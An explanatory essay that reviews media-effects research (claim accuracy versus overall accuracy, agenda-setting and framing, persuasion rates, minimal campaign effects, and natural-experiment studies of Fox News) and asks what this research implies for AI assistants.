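# Does accuracy determine influence? What research on news media implies for AI assistants

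## What do accuracy and influence mean, and how is influence measured?

Media effects research is the study of how news, advertising and political campaigns change what people believe and do. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have worked on it for about a century, focusing mostly on newspapers, radio and television. The same questions now apply to AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce new text).

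One of those questions is how making mistakes affects a source's influence. An outlet can be often wrong and still widely followed, and people have argued for decades about whether Fox News, the American cable channel, is an example. Errors might reduce an outlet's influence, because audiences learn to discount what they hear. They might make no difference, because most of the audience never finds out. Or they might increase its influence, if the false or lopsided version of a story is more exciting or more welcome than the true one.

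In *Persuasion*, a survey of the field evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) contrast two views of persuasion. The journalist Walter Lippmann, writing in 1922, saw citizens as easy for the powerful to manipulate. Later writers, such as the economist Anthony Downs, treated even self-interested messages as a useful source of information. Much of the disagreement is about how audiences respond to messages they have reason to doubt. Testing that requires definitions of accuracy and influence.

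### Claim accuracy and overall accuracy

Here is an invented item from a local newspaper.

> Burglaries in Harwick rose by 20% in June, the month after the council began switching off street lights at midnight. Police recorded 12 break-ins, up from 10 in May. "I don't feel safe walking home," said one resident. The council has no plans to turn the lights back on.

Suppose every sentence is true, but burglaries in Harwick go up every June, when people leave their windows open. This was the lowest June figure in ten years, and 11 of the 12 break-ins happened in daylight. The reader comes away wrongly believing that there is a crime wave and that dark streets caused it.

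Claim accuracy is the share of a source's checkable statements that are true, judged one at a time. Overall accuracy is whether the impression a source leaves is true, given what it stresses and omits. The Harwick item scores 100% on claim accuracy but fails on overall accuracy. A report that mistakenly gave the June total as 13 but included the ten-year trend would score lower on claim accuracy and still leave its readers better informed.

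Claim accuracy is easier to measure than overall accuracy, because a fact-checker can count false claims. Measuring overall accuracy requires someone to judge which missing facts mattered. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) similarly divide media bias into distortion and filtering. Distortion includes false reports and the needless withholding of facts. Filtering is the selecting and summarising that an outlet must do because it has far more facts than room. A truthful report is always at least as useful to the reader as a distorted one, but there is usually no such standard for comparing ways of filtering. The three economists conclude that one can often say that one outlet is to the right of another, but only in special cases that an outlet is unbiased.

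From here on, "slant" means a consistent tilt towards one side in selection, emphasis or wording, with or without false claims. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) illustrates it with two imaginary newspapers that report a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything false. One runs the figure under a headline about recession fears, with a gloomy economist and a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other announces a turnaround and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist. Wording alone can contribute to slant. Gentzkow and his co-authors give the example of a 2003 battle in Iraq in which US forces killed "at least 54" people according to one American outlet and "as many as 54" according to another.

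Three further terms describe how coverage can influence people without telling them what to conclude. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think are important, through the amount of coverage each receives. Priming is influence over which issues people use to judge a politician or party. Framing is presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others. If the Harwick paper runs burglary stories for a month, readers may come to rank crime above schools (agenda-setting) and start to judge the mayor by the crime figures (priming). By linking the burglaries to the street lights, the paper also presents them as an issue of the council's lighting budget rather than of window locks (framing).

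Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish agenda-setting and priming, which concern whether people think about an issue, from framing, which concerns how they think about it. They suspect that exposure alone may be enough to set an agenda, while framing probably works only if the reader is paying attention. They also describe agenda-setting as a strong correlation between coverage and perceived importance, whereas Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, define it as cause and effect. The causal definition is the one that matters for influence, but causation is harder to establish than correlation because editors also cover what their readers already care about.

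### From message to opinion

Influence here means the difference between what people think or do after receiving a message and what they would have thought or done without it. Agreement between an outlet and its audience doesn't show influence. In a survey of nine mostly Muslim countries, CNN viewers were 30% more likely than people who watched neither channel to believe that Arabs carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Al Jazeera viewers were 40% less likely. The channels may have persuaded their viewers, but as DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Political Impact of Media Bias* about this survey and others like it, people may also choose channels that match what they already believe. To separate persuasion from choice, researchers either assign messages at random or look for cases where, by accident, some places received a channel and similar places didn't.

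To change someone's opinion, a message has to be available, and the person has to receive it, accept it, and still hold the new view when it matters, such as on polling day. Accuracy could affect any of these four steps, though in a different way each time.

Gatekeepers control what is available. An editor decides what to print, a cable company with a limited number of slots decides which channels to carry, and a social media platform decides what to show. Accuracy affects these decisions to the extent that gatekeepers check for it and care about it.

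Reception depends on what audiences want, so accuracy attracts an audience only if that audience wants it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's mathematical model, readers who want only information dislike slant because they must work to undo it, and newspapers that serve them report the facts without it. If readers also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, newspapers slant towards those beliefs, and competition lowers prices without reducing the slant. Error could therefore add to a source's power at this link, by making the source more agreeable to read.

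Whether viewers accept a report depends on how reliable they think its source is. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe two kinds of viewer. The first knows that a channel favours the Republicans, expects it to exaggerate good news about them and leave out the bad, and discounts its reports accordingly. On average the slant doesn't move this viewer, though a new channel can still be persuasive until its leaning becomes clear. The second also learns about the leaning but underestimates how much it affects the reports, and so stays persuaded permanently. A source that people trust therefore keeps its influence even if it is unreliable, and a careful source loses influence if people distrust it. Most viewers can't independently check most of what they hear, so their estimate of a source's reliability can stay far from the truth for a long time.

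Experiments most often miss the last link, which is whether the effect lasts. Researchers who show people a political advertisement in a laboratory usually ask about their vote straight afterwards, and DellaVigna and Kaplan warn that if the effect fades, advertisements in a real campaign would have much less influence. Accuracy may help a belief last. Someone who hears a false claim that local unemployment has doubled can look around and begin to doubt it, but most people can't check a false story about a foreign war against their daily lives.

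### Units of effect

Studies of influence report their results in several units, and readers can easily mistake a large number in one unit for a large number in another.

Percentage points measure changes in a share. A party that goes from 50% to 51% of the vote has gained 1 percentage point (and 2% more votes, if turnout stays the same). In a two-party race the other side loses that point, so the gap between them changes by 2 points.

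In survey experiments, including many in which an AI assistant argues about politics, people mark their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers report the average movement in points. These are not percentage points of the vote, because somebody whose support for a candidate drops from 90 to 80 will still vote for that candidate, while somebody whose support drops from 51 to 49 may not. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everybody moved by 3 or that one person in ten moved by 30.

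To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If opinions on a policy have a standard deviation of 30 points, a shift of 3 points is 0.1 standard deviations. The same shift is 0.3 standard deviations on an issue where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is 10 points.

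Measured influence also depends on whether the average includes people who never received the message. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment with 29,380 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, and randomly chose some households for a visit from a canvasser urging them to vote. Turnout was 47.2% in the group assigned to canvassing and 44.8% in the group left alone. The 2.4-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. But the canvassers reached only 27.9% of their group, because many people were out or didn't open the door. If a visit that never took place had no effect, the whole 2.4 points must come from that 27.9%, and 2.4 divided by 0.279 is about 8.6 points. This is the complier effect, the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned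 to it.

A campaign manager deciding whether to pay for canvassers would want to know the intent-to-treat effect. The complier effect is closer to the effect of the conversation itself on the kind of person who answers the door, and it may be different for people who never do.

### The persuasion rate

Neither figure allows for the people who needed no persuading. The persuasion rate does. It is the percentage of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour the message changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it to compare studies of voters, shoppers, donors and investors, and give the formula as

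f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Two hypothetical counties are alike except that cable companies in North County carry a new television station favouring Party A. A few people in South County watch the station by satellite.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| yT | share voting for Party A in the treatment group (North) | 51% |
| yC | share voting for Party A in the control group (South) | 50% |
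| eT | share of the treatment group that watches the station | 30% |
| eC | share of the control group that watches the station | 5% |
| y0 | share that would vote for Party A if the station did not exist | about 50% |

Researchers can't observe y0 directly, so they usually substitute yC, which is safe when few people in the control group receive the message or when the effect is small. Here the exact value of y0 would be 49.8% rather than 50%, so the substitution barely changes the answer. The calculation is then 100 × 0.01 / 0.25 × 1 / 0.50, or 8%.

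Out of every 1,000 voters, North County has 300 viewers and South County has 50, so cable has added 250. Half of those 250 would have voted for Party A anyway, which leaves 125 people to persuade. The station persuades 10 of them, or 8%. Those 10 votes per 1,000 raise Party A's vote share by 1 percentage point.

This is why a persuasion rate can be large while the total vote barely changes. The change in the vote is the rate multiplied by the extra share of people reached and by the share not yet convinced. Here, 8% × 25% × 50% gives a 1-point gain. If the counties that carry the station hold only a third of the country's voters, the national shift is a third of a point. A given shift implies a higher rate when the added audience is smaller. If cable had added only 50 viewers per 1,000 voters, the same 1-point gain would imply a rate of 40%. In a more extreme example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow,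 a mailing raises turnout by 1 point even though only 10% of the target group receives it and 80% would have voted anyway, so the rate is 50%.

A less persuasive message can also have more influence than a more persuasive one if far more people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2024), misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than the flagged falsehoods, but produced more scepticism about the vaccine because so many more people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the ratio of total impact as 46 to 1, and describes the more damaging material as factual.

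The persuasion rate has weaknesses. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the formula divides the effect on compliers, the people who receive a message only because it became available to them, by the share of unconvinced people in the whole population, which compliers may not resemble. Suppose a new channel adds 5% of voters to its audience, all of them undecided, and persuades 80% of them. The vote moves by 4 points. The formula gives a persuasion rate of 160% instead of 80%, because it applies the share of convinced people in the whole population, here one half, to these new viewers. In the published version of the paper, Jun and Lee conclude that the usual measure often overstates the real rate.

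They also show that the data from the two invented counties establish very little unless we assume that viewers are typical. Even if the station never turns anyone away from Party A, the persuasion rate for the whole electorate could be anywhere between 2% and 100%, because 70% of voters in North County don't watch and we have no data on how they would react if they did. DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect the rate to vary with the quality of the message and with what the audience already believed. A rate of 8% among people who chose to watch a television station is therefore an unreliable guide to how the same content would affect people who didn't seek it out.

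## How much do media and campaigns change political opinions at all?

If news and campaigns hardly ever change anyone's mind, they have little influence for accuracy to affect. Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that media and campaigns mostly reinforce the opinions people already have and seldom change them, a view known as limited or minimal effects. Later researchers rejected it, and more recent ones have partly revived it with much better evidence.

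### Erie County and the case for reinforcement

During the 1940 American presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of Columbia University had the same group of about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, interviewed repeatedly from May to November. Ordinary polls questioned different people each time, so a 2-point rise in Roosevelt's support could mean that 2% of voters had come over to him, or that 20% had come and 18% had left. Returning to the same people showed who had changed their minds, and the interviewers could also ask them what they had been reading and hearing.

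Roughly half of the Columbia team's panel had picked a side by May and kept to it until November, and only about 8% switched parties. People also paid more attention to their own side's campaign, an example of selective exposure, the tendency to choose sources one already agrees with or to avoid politics altogether. *A New Era of Minimal Effects* (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008) quotes the Columbia team's complaint that men of good will worried about keeping the channels of expression free while the consumers of ideas "erect high tariff walls against alien notions".

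Panel members who did change their minds often credited other people rather than a newspaper or the radio. In 1955 Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this finding into the two-step flow model, in which the media mainly reach an attentive minority, who pass on what they learn to family, friends and workmates. Joseph Klapper reviewed the research in his 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, and concluded that the media usually reinforce existing opinions because they work alongside group loyalties and selective exposure. In *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman gave Klapper much of the credit for ending the assumption that exposure equals persuasion.

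The Erie County study had no control group, though. Everyone in the panel lived through the same campaign, so the interviews could show whether people changed their minds but not whether the media influenced them. If a daily Republican newspaper kept a Republican from switching to Roosevelt, he appears in the results as unaffected by the media. Bennett and Iyengar add that the study predates television and that parties, churches and unions had much more influence over people then. They also cite the sociologist Todd Gitlin, who argued in 1978 that the Columbia data only partly supported the conclusions people drew from them.

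Surveys can also hide media effects by mismeasuring how much news people watch. Suppose people who watch a lot of news move by 10 points during a campaign and people who watch little don't move at all. If a quarter of each group misreport their viewing and end up in the wrong category, those recorded as heavy viewers will appear to move by 7.5 points and those recorded as light viewers by 2.5, so the survey will show only half of the real difference. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for this kind of error in data from the 1980 presidential campaign and found several strong effects, especially from network television news.

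By 2000 many political scientists had rejected the old view that campaigns have little effect. Iyengar and Simon (2000) argued in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects* that campaigns were more potent than most people believed. They also counted more things as effects, including what voters learn and which issues they think about. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what to count. If a campaign teaches a million people the candidates' tax plans but changes none of their votes, it has had a large effect only if learning counts as one.

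### Why attentive people can be hard to move

In a 1992 book, the political scientist John Zaller proposed a three-step model, called Receive-Accept-Sample, to explain how media could be powerful and still seem weak.

1. **Receive.** A person has to come across a message and take it in. People who follow politics closely do this far more often than people who don't.
2. **Accept.** The person then accepts the message or rejects it, depending on whether it fits their existing values and loyalties. Spotting a conflict takes knowledge. Somebody who follows politics will recognise an argument as coming from the other party and will have a counter-argument ready, while somebody who doesn't may just find it reasonable.
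3. **Sample.** Each accepted message leaves behind a consideration, meaning a reason to lean one way or the other. When a pollster asks for an opinion, people seldom have one stored. They average whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

This example uses invented numbers to show what follows from the first two steps. A Democratic president argues for a trade treaty, and we consider only Republican voters.

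| Attention to politics | Receive the argument | Accept it, if received | Accept it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The most attentive Republicans hear the argument nine times as often as the least attentive, but hardly any more of them are persuaded. Moderately attentive Republicans are persuaded most often, because they pay enough attention to hear the president but not enough to resist the argument. Guess and Coppock (2020), describing the model, point out that this pattern also depends on how far political leaders agree. If Republican leaders backed the treaty too, attentive Republicans would have no reason to reject the argument. If 90% of them heard it and 80% of those accepted it, 72% would be persuaded, and the most attentive group would become the easiest to persuade.

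Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended this kind of model to two opposed streams of messages. Suppose that each party's advertising wins over 80 of every 1,000 undecided voters. The gains cancel, so polls taken before and after the campaign show no change, even though both parties' advertising has a large effect. If one party stopped advertising, it would lose those 80 voters.

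This makes limited effects hard to test with polls. A better test would send one side's message to people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and leave the rest of the campaign unchanged.

### What happened when researchers ran the test

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) gathered 40 field experiments and similar studies that measured how letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements from American campaigns affected people's choice of candidate. When the contact came within two months of a general election, the average effect was about zero. Their best guess was that a contact persuades 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175.

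Face-to-face conversation seemed the most likely exception because it is good at raising turnout. But the average effect in the eight existing studies of personal contact late in a campaign was minus 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could easily have been anywhere from minus 5 to plus 1. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door.

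In the randomised experiments, Working America first recruited voters by post for online surveys. The surveys asked dozens of questions on different subjects, which made it harder to connect them with the canvasser who came later. The canvasser confirmed who had answered the door before starting either a persuasive script or a placebo. Kalla and Broockman compared the people in each group who had answered the door, so their figures are complier effects, meaning effects on the people canvassers reached. Nearly all of these studies found no effect on how people voted on election day.

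Opposing messages can't explain this result, because voters in both groups saw the same opposing advertisements and the other party couldn't know whom to target in reply. A stronger objection is that someone who has already received a hundred leaflets may ignore the next one even though the first hundred worked. Kalla and Broockman answer that no other canvasser visited the great majority of voters in their studies, and that similar contact does persuade people in hard-fought primaries. That is a good answer for canvassing, but the experiments can't show the total effect of news and advertising, because everyone in them was still exposed to both.

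Their explanation is that by October most voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember and can see a party label beside each candidate's name, so one more leaflet adds nothing.

A small average effect could still hide large effects on particular people, or effects in opposite directions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such variation during the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, over 29 separate weeks between March and November. Each week, a new sample of Americans saw either real campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, then answered questions about the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions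 by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance even with a sample that large.

Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. The weekly results also show how selective publication can mislead readers. If 59 different teams had run these experiments and journals had printed only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few dramatic effects, including a gain of 0.43 points in the campaign's last days (as corrected in the paper's *Errata*), and theorists would have had to explain why that advertisement worked so well.

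These viewers had agreed to watch and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the same advertisement may well have an effect smaller than 0.7 points when people see it at home. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements outside the survey setting by randomising them across voting precincts and measuring actual votes. The advertisements made more than 1.1 million impressions and had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

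### A new era of minimal effects?

Experiments on campaign messages provide little evidence about the effects of ordinary news, because people choose their news for themselves. Bennett and Iyengar argued that, because of this choice, media effects were becoming minimal again.

In their account, the strong effects that researchers found from the 1960s to the 1990s depended on a particular kind of audience. At their height, the evening newscasts of the three American networks had more than 70 million viewers combined. Perhaps half of them had no special interest in news and were waiting for the comedy that came on next. Because the networks offered much the same balanced coverage, viewers met arguments they hadn't gone looking for. Cable television and the internet ended this by letting people who disliked politics watch sport or cookery instead, and people with strong views find a channel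 that matched them. Between 1968 and 2003, the network news audience fell by more than 30 million.

Bennett and Iyengar support their second point with an experiment by Iyengar and Kyu Hahn, who attached the names of different news organisations to the same headlines. Republicans preferred stories labelled Fox News, while Democrats avoided them in favour of CNN and National Public Radio. The pattern held even for stories about travel and sport. Bennett and Iyengar argue that if people mostly hear views they already hold, the news can do little except reinforce those views.

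Reinforcement can protect a false belief as well as a true one. After news reports showed that the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons were unfounded, the share of Democrats who said American forces had found no weapons of mass destruction rose by about 30 percentage points. The share of Republicans who said American forces had found such weapons hardly changed, so accurate reporting had very limited effects on the people who held the false belief.

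Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in the same journal. They argued that reinforcement is itself a form of persuasion, so media still affect an audience that hears only its own side. They also argued that people who prefer news they agree with don't necessarily avoid news they disagree with, and that entertainment carries political messages to people who never chose them. They suggested that people may think harder about material they have sought out than about material pushed at them.

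Garrett's evidence on avoidance came from *Echo chambers online* (2009), which tracked what 727 readers of two partisan news sites chose to read. They were drawn to stories that supported their opinions, but a story that challenged them was only marginally less likely to be read. Bennett and Iyengar responded in *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication* with a study in which 94% of political blog readers read only blogs from one side. Both findings can be true, since someone can read only one side's blogs and still come across the other side's arguments in ordinary news.

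Their answer on reinforcement is stronger. Researchers can't tell from the opinions of people who chose a channel whether it reinforced those opinions or merely attracted people who already held them. Calling the outcome reinforcement instead of persuasion doesn't solve this problem, but an experiment that takes choice into account might.

### Why laboratory effects are larger

By the late 1950s, psychologists were regularly changing people's opinions in laboratory experiments, while survey researchers found that campaigns changed very few. Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who had run many of the experiments, explained in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (Hovland, 1959) how both findings could be right.

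People in an experiment have to sit through the message, whereas a real campaign mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes, while surveys may measure them weeks later, after people have talked to friends and heard the other side. In many experiments, people received the message from a teacher or in a classroom, which gave it extra authority. Experimenters also tended to pick topics on which opinions could shift, such as unfamiliar technical questions, because they could compare methods of persuasion only if some opinions changed. Survey researchers studied votes, which people often base on lifelong loyalties.

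The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson tested Hovland's point about captive audiences. They randomly assigned half of their participants to liberal, conservative or entertainment programmes and let the other half choose among the same programmes. Partisan shows had less effect overall on the people who could choose, since many of them chose entertainment. But this comparison treats everyone with a choice as one group, so it can't isolate the effect of Fox News on people who would choose to watch it.

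In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues combined the two approaches in a study of 7,298 Americans. They first asked participants whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC (a left-leaning cable channel) or the Food Network. After some unrelated tasks, they assigned half of them an article at random and let the others choose. The political articles were about legalising marijuana and were almost identical apart from the passages for or against it.

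Among people given a choice, 61% of Republicans chose Fox News and 12% chose MSNBC, while 45% of Democrats chose MSNBC and 24% chose Fox News. Fox readers were then 16 points more conservative about marijuana than MSNBC readers on a scale of 0 to 100. That gap alone doesn't show that the channels have a large effect on opinions, because Republicans and Democrats tended to choose different channels.

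In the half of the experiment that assigned articles at random, reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinion by 4 points among people who had said they preferred the Food Network. The effect was 3.5 points among those who preferred Fox News, and smaller and statistically insignificant among those who preferred MSNBC. One article could therefore produce about a quarter of the gap between the audiences. The years of news these readers had already seen may have caused some of the rest.

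The 4-point figure also shows the effect of selective exposure. People who would rather read about grocery shopping are clearly persuadable, but 30% of those given a choice read about it and saw no political article. Real life offers far more distractions than one food channel. In a pretest with several entertainment options, such a large majority chose entertainment that the full study would have been too expensive to run.

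Stated preferences are only a rough guide to what people read. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,513 Americans, most of whom let a company record their web browsing. People who mainly sought entertainment were again open to persuasion from either side. Those whose browsing leaned heavily towards one side changed little, and mostly in response to the channel they already agreed with. Asking people what they preferred had made partisans seem more open to the opposing channel than their browsing records suggested.

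### When effects are small, and when they are not

The evidence for limited effects is strongest for an additional campaign message late in a general election, when voters already know each candidate's party. Effects are larger when fewer of these conditions hold.

Party labels seem to matter a great deal. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns had clear effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures, which often have no party label. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did not find that advertisements worked better during the primaries, but they asked people how they would vote in the general election, so their study doesn't directly test whether party labels matter.

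The effect of campaign contact also depends on timing. When campaigns contacted people many months before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average gain was about 3 percentage points, excluding one unusually noisy study. The two earlier studies that measured again later found that the gain had faded. A campaign that tests its message in spring can therefore easily overestimate how well it works.

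Campaigns can sometimes find voters who can still be persuaded. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded, then focused on them. In one state, this approach brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls and experience. It didn't work everywhere, and few campaigns can afford it.

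Opinions on issues are often easier to change than votes, especially when the parties haven't taken clear sides. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues chose marijuana as their issue partly because the gap between the parties was small. Bennett and Iyengar also make an exception for huge stories that run in every outlet at once, which can reach people who normally avoid politics. They expect the amount of coverage to keep influencing which issues people consider important.

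None of these experiments changed a person's whole supply of news for years. The Fox News studies in the next section come closer, because they compare towns that received the channel with towns that didn't.

Even a very small effect can decide an election, as Coppock says of his own results in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University summary. An official margin of 537 votes in Florida settled the 2000 presidential election. If contact persuades 1 voter in 800, and each of those voters switches sides, Al Gore's campaign could have reversed the result by reaching about 215,000 more people.

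## Do partisan and unreliable outlets change votes?

In October 2003, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22% of Americans overall. If watching Fox caused the whole difference, it had persuaded 14% of the viewers who would not otherwise have believed this. But the figures would look much the same if people who already believed in the weapons preferred Fox.

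According to DellaVigna and Kaplan, the gap remained even after the researchers accounted for people's party. Accounting for party doesn't solve the problem, because members of the same party differ too. Suppose half of all Republicans strongly support the war, and 60% of these supporters watch Fox and 40% believe in the weapons. Among the other half, 20% watch Fox and 20% believe. Even if Fox influences no one, 35% of Republican viewers will believe in the weapons, compared with 27% of Republican non-viewers.

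Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who receives which news. In 2005 Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave some people in a Virginia county free subscriptions to the left-leaning *Washington Post* and others to the right-leaning *Washington Times*. After that autumn's election for governor, 36% of the *Post* group said they had voted for the Democrat, compared with 29% of people who received neither paper. The *Times* group also leaned more towards the Democrat, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers attributed this to Republican scandals in the news, which people who received either paper read about. If so, the events mattered more than the slant. But the study had only 1,011 participants and relied on them to report their own votes.

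### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch's launch of Fox News in October 1996 created a natural experiment, a situation in which accident, rather than a researcher, decides who receives something. Most American towns had a single cable company with a limited number of channel slots, and Fox had to negotiate with each company separately. TCI signed early, and by November 2000 its buyer, AT&T Broadband, carried Fox in 32.5% of the towns it served. Adelphia signed late and carried Fox in only 7.5%. Whether people could watch Fox therefore depended partly on which cable company served their town.

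DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used this uneven rollout to study 9,256 towns in 28 states. They measured how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed in each town between 1996 and 2000, allowing for differences in population and cable service. Republicans gained 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points more when the comparison was within the same county.

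The towns that had Fox by 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996. Towns that received Fox between 2000 and 2003 also showed no extra Republican gain in 2000. These checks make it less likely that Fox just happened to reach towns that were already moving to the right. However, an earlier draft of the paper had found no effect.

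About 35% of households could get Fox, so the national gain was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. That is small compared with the 3.5-point Republican gain across all these towns, but it was probably still enough to decide such a close election.

The persuasion rate among viewers who weren't already voting Republican could be anywhere from 3% to 28%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about who counts as a viewer. In the audience survey, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past seven days. Among those who kept a diary for the survey, only 3.5% recorded watching Fox for a full half-hour during the week. The votes gained are the same either way, so the smaller audience gives the higher rate.

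| Towns compared within | Republican gain | Extra viewers, by recall | Persuasion rate | Extra viewers, by diary | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same district | 0.42 points | 12.7% of residents | 3.4% | 3.7% of residents | 11.6% |
| the same county | 0.69 points | 8.6% of residents | 8.3% | 2.5% of residents | 28.3% |

Each rate is almost exactly the gain divided by the extra viewers, because the corrections for turnout and for people who already voted Republican cancel out. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the recall figures by scaling up the diary figures, using the ratio between the two measures for CNN. The lower rates are right if people who watched for a few minutes a week could be influenced, and the higher rates are right if only regular viewers could be.

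Besides promoting George W. Bush, Fox raised the vote for Republican Senate candidates by about 0.7 points in towns with the channel, even though it hardly covered most of their races. In the two months before the election, its two main talk shows mentioned Hillary Clinton and her opponent in New York 99 times, and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Yet the effect in New York was no larger than elsewhere. Viewers seem to have moved towards the Republican Party in general rather than towards the politicians they heard about.

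The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition weakened it. It was larger in Democratic areas, where Fox also seems to have raised turnout. One explanation is that Fox brought out conservatives in those areas who had not been voting.

If viewers learn to discount a slanted channel, its influence should fade. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in Fox News's effect between 2000 and 2004. That counts against viewers learning quickly, but Fox's audience was also growing, and its effect on new viewers could have hidden a decline among existing ones.

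### Channel numbers and a much larger estimate

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 did have it. With better data, the estimated Republican gain fell from 0.4–0.7 points to 0.26–0.36 points.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer use the channel's rollout to measure its influence. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used Fox's channel number in each local line-up. Yurukoglu explained in the American Economic Association's *The partisan news effect on politics* (2017) that the idea came from a merger dispute. Bloomberg had complained that Comcast, a cable company about to acquire a rival business channel, might move Bloomberg to a number like 400, where nobody would watch it.

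Channel position is an example of an instrument, something that affects how much people watch a channel but is not otherwise connected with how they vote. Cable companies added many channels in the late 1990s and often numbered them in the order they arrived. Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in the next because the companies there had upgraded their equipment at different times. Companies then mostly kept the same numbers to avoid confusing customers.

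Martin and Yurukoglu tested whether cable companies had given Fox lower channel numbers in conservative places, and found that they had not. Their most convincing check used satellite subscribers, who see the same national line-up wherever they live. If Fox had low cable numbers in places where it was already popular, satellite subscribers in the same postal areas would also have watched more of it, but they didn't.

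Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes a week to average viewing and 0.3 percentage points to the Republican vote in 2008. The average includes people who never watch, so the change in the vote could have come from a small group who watched much more. If one person in 60 began watching for 2.5 hours a week and nobody else changed, average viewing would rise by the same 2.5 minutes. Fox would then need to persuade 18% of the new viewers to raise the Republican vote by 0.3 points. That is still a large effect, but it is within the range from the earlier study.

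The estimate is not very precise. Comparisons between areas in the same state showed a clear effect, while comparisons within the same county showed an effect of similar size that was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu found no clear effect for MSNBC, which had a smaller audience.

They then built a mathematical model of the electorate, in which people choose channels close to their own views and those views gradually move towards what they watch. When they used it to simulate elections without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the vote fell by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's audience had roughly doubled and its coverage had moved further to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was larger than he and Martin had expected.

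The statistician Andrew Gelman rejected the 6-point figure in *No, I don't buy that claim that Fox news is shifting the vote* (2019). He noted that Barack Obama beat John McCain by 53% to 46% in 2008, and that by this estimate he would have won by about 59% to 40% without Fox. Gelman had three objections. The estimate comes from changes of a few minutes a week in average viewing, whereas removing Fox would change it by about an hour, and the effect per minute might shrink over that range. The simulation removes Fox and changes nothing else, but some viewers would find another conservative outlet. Selective publication also tends to exaggerate effects.

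A reader replied to Gelman that the simulation is better understood as describing a country in which Fox had never existed, where a 59–40 result wouldn't follow because both parties would have adopted different policies. The reader may well be right, but then no election could confirm the 6-point figure.

Another reason not to multiply the small effect up to the whole audience is that people whose viewing depends on whether Fox is channel 25 or channel 65 probably have weaker political loyalties than people who would look for it anywhere. Martin and Yurukoglu acknowledge that this probably makes these viewers easier to persuade. They try to allow for such differences in their model, but their estimate then depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

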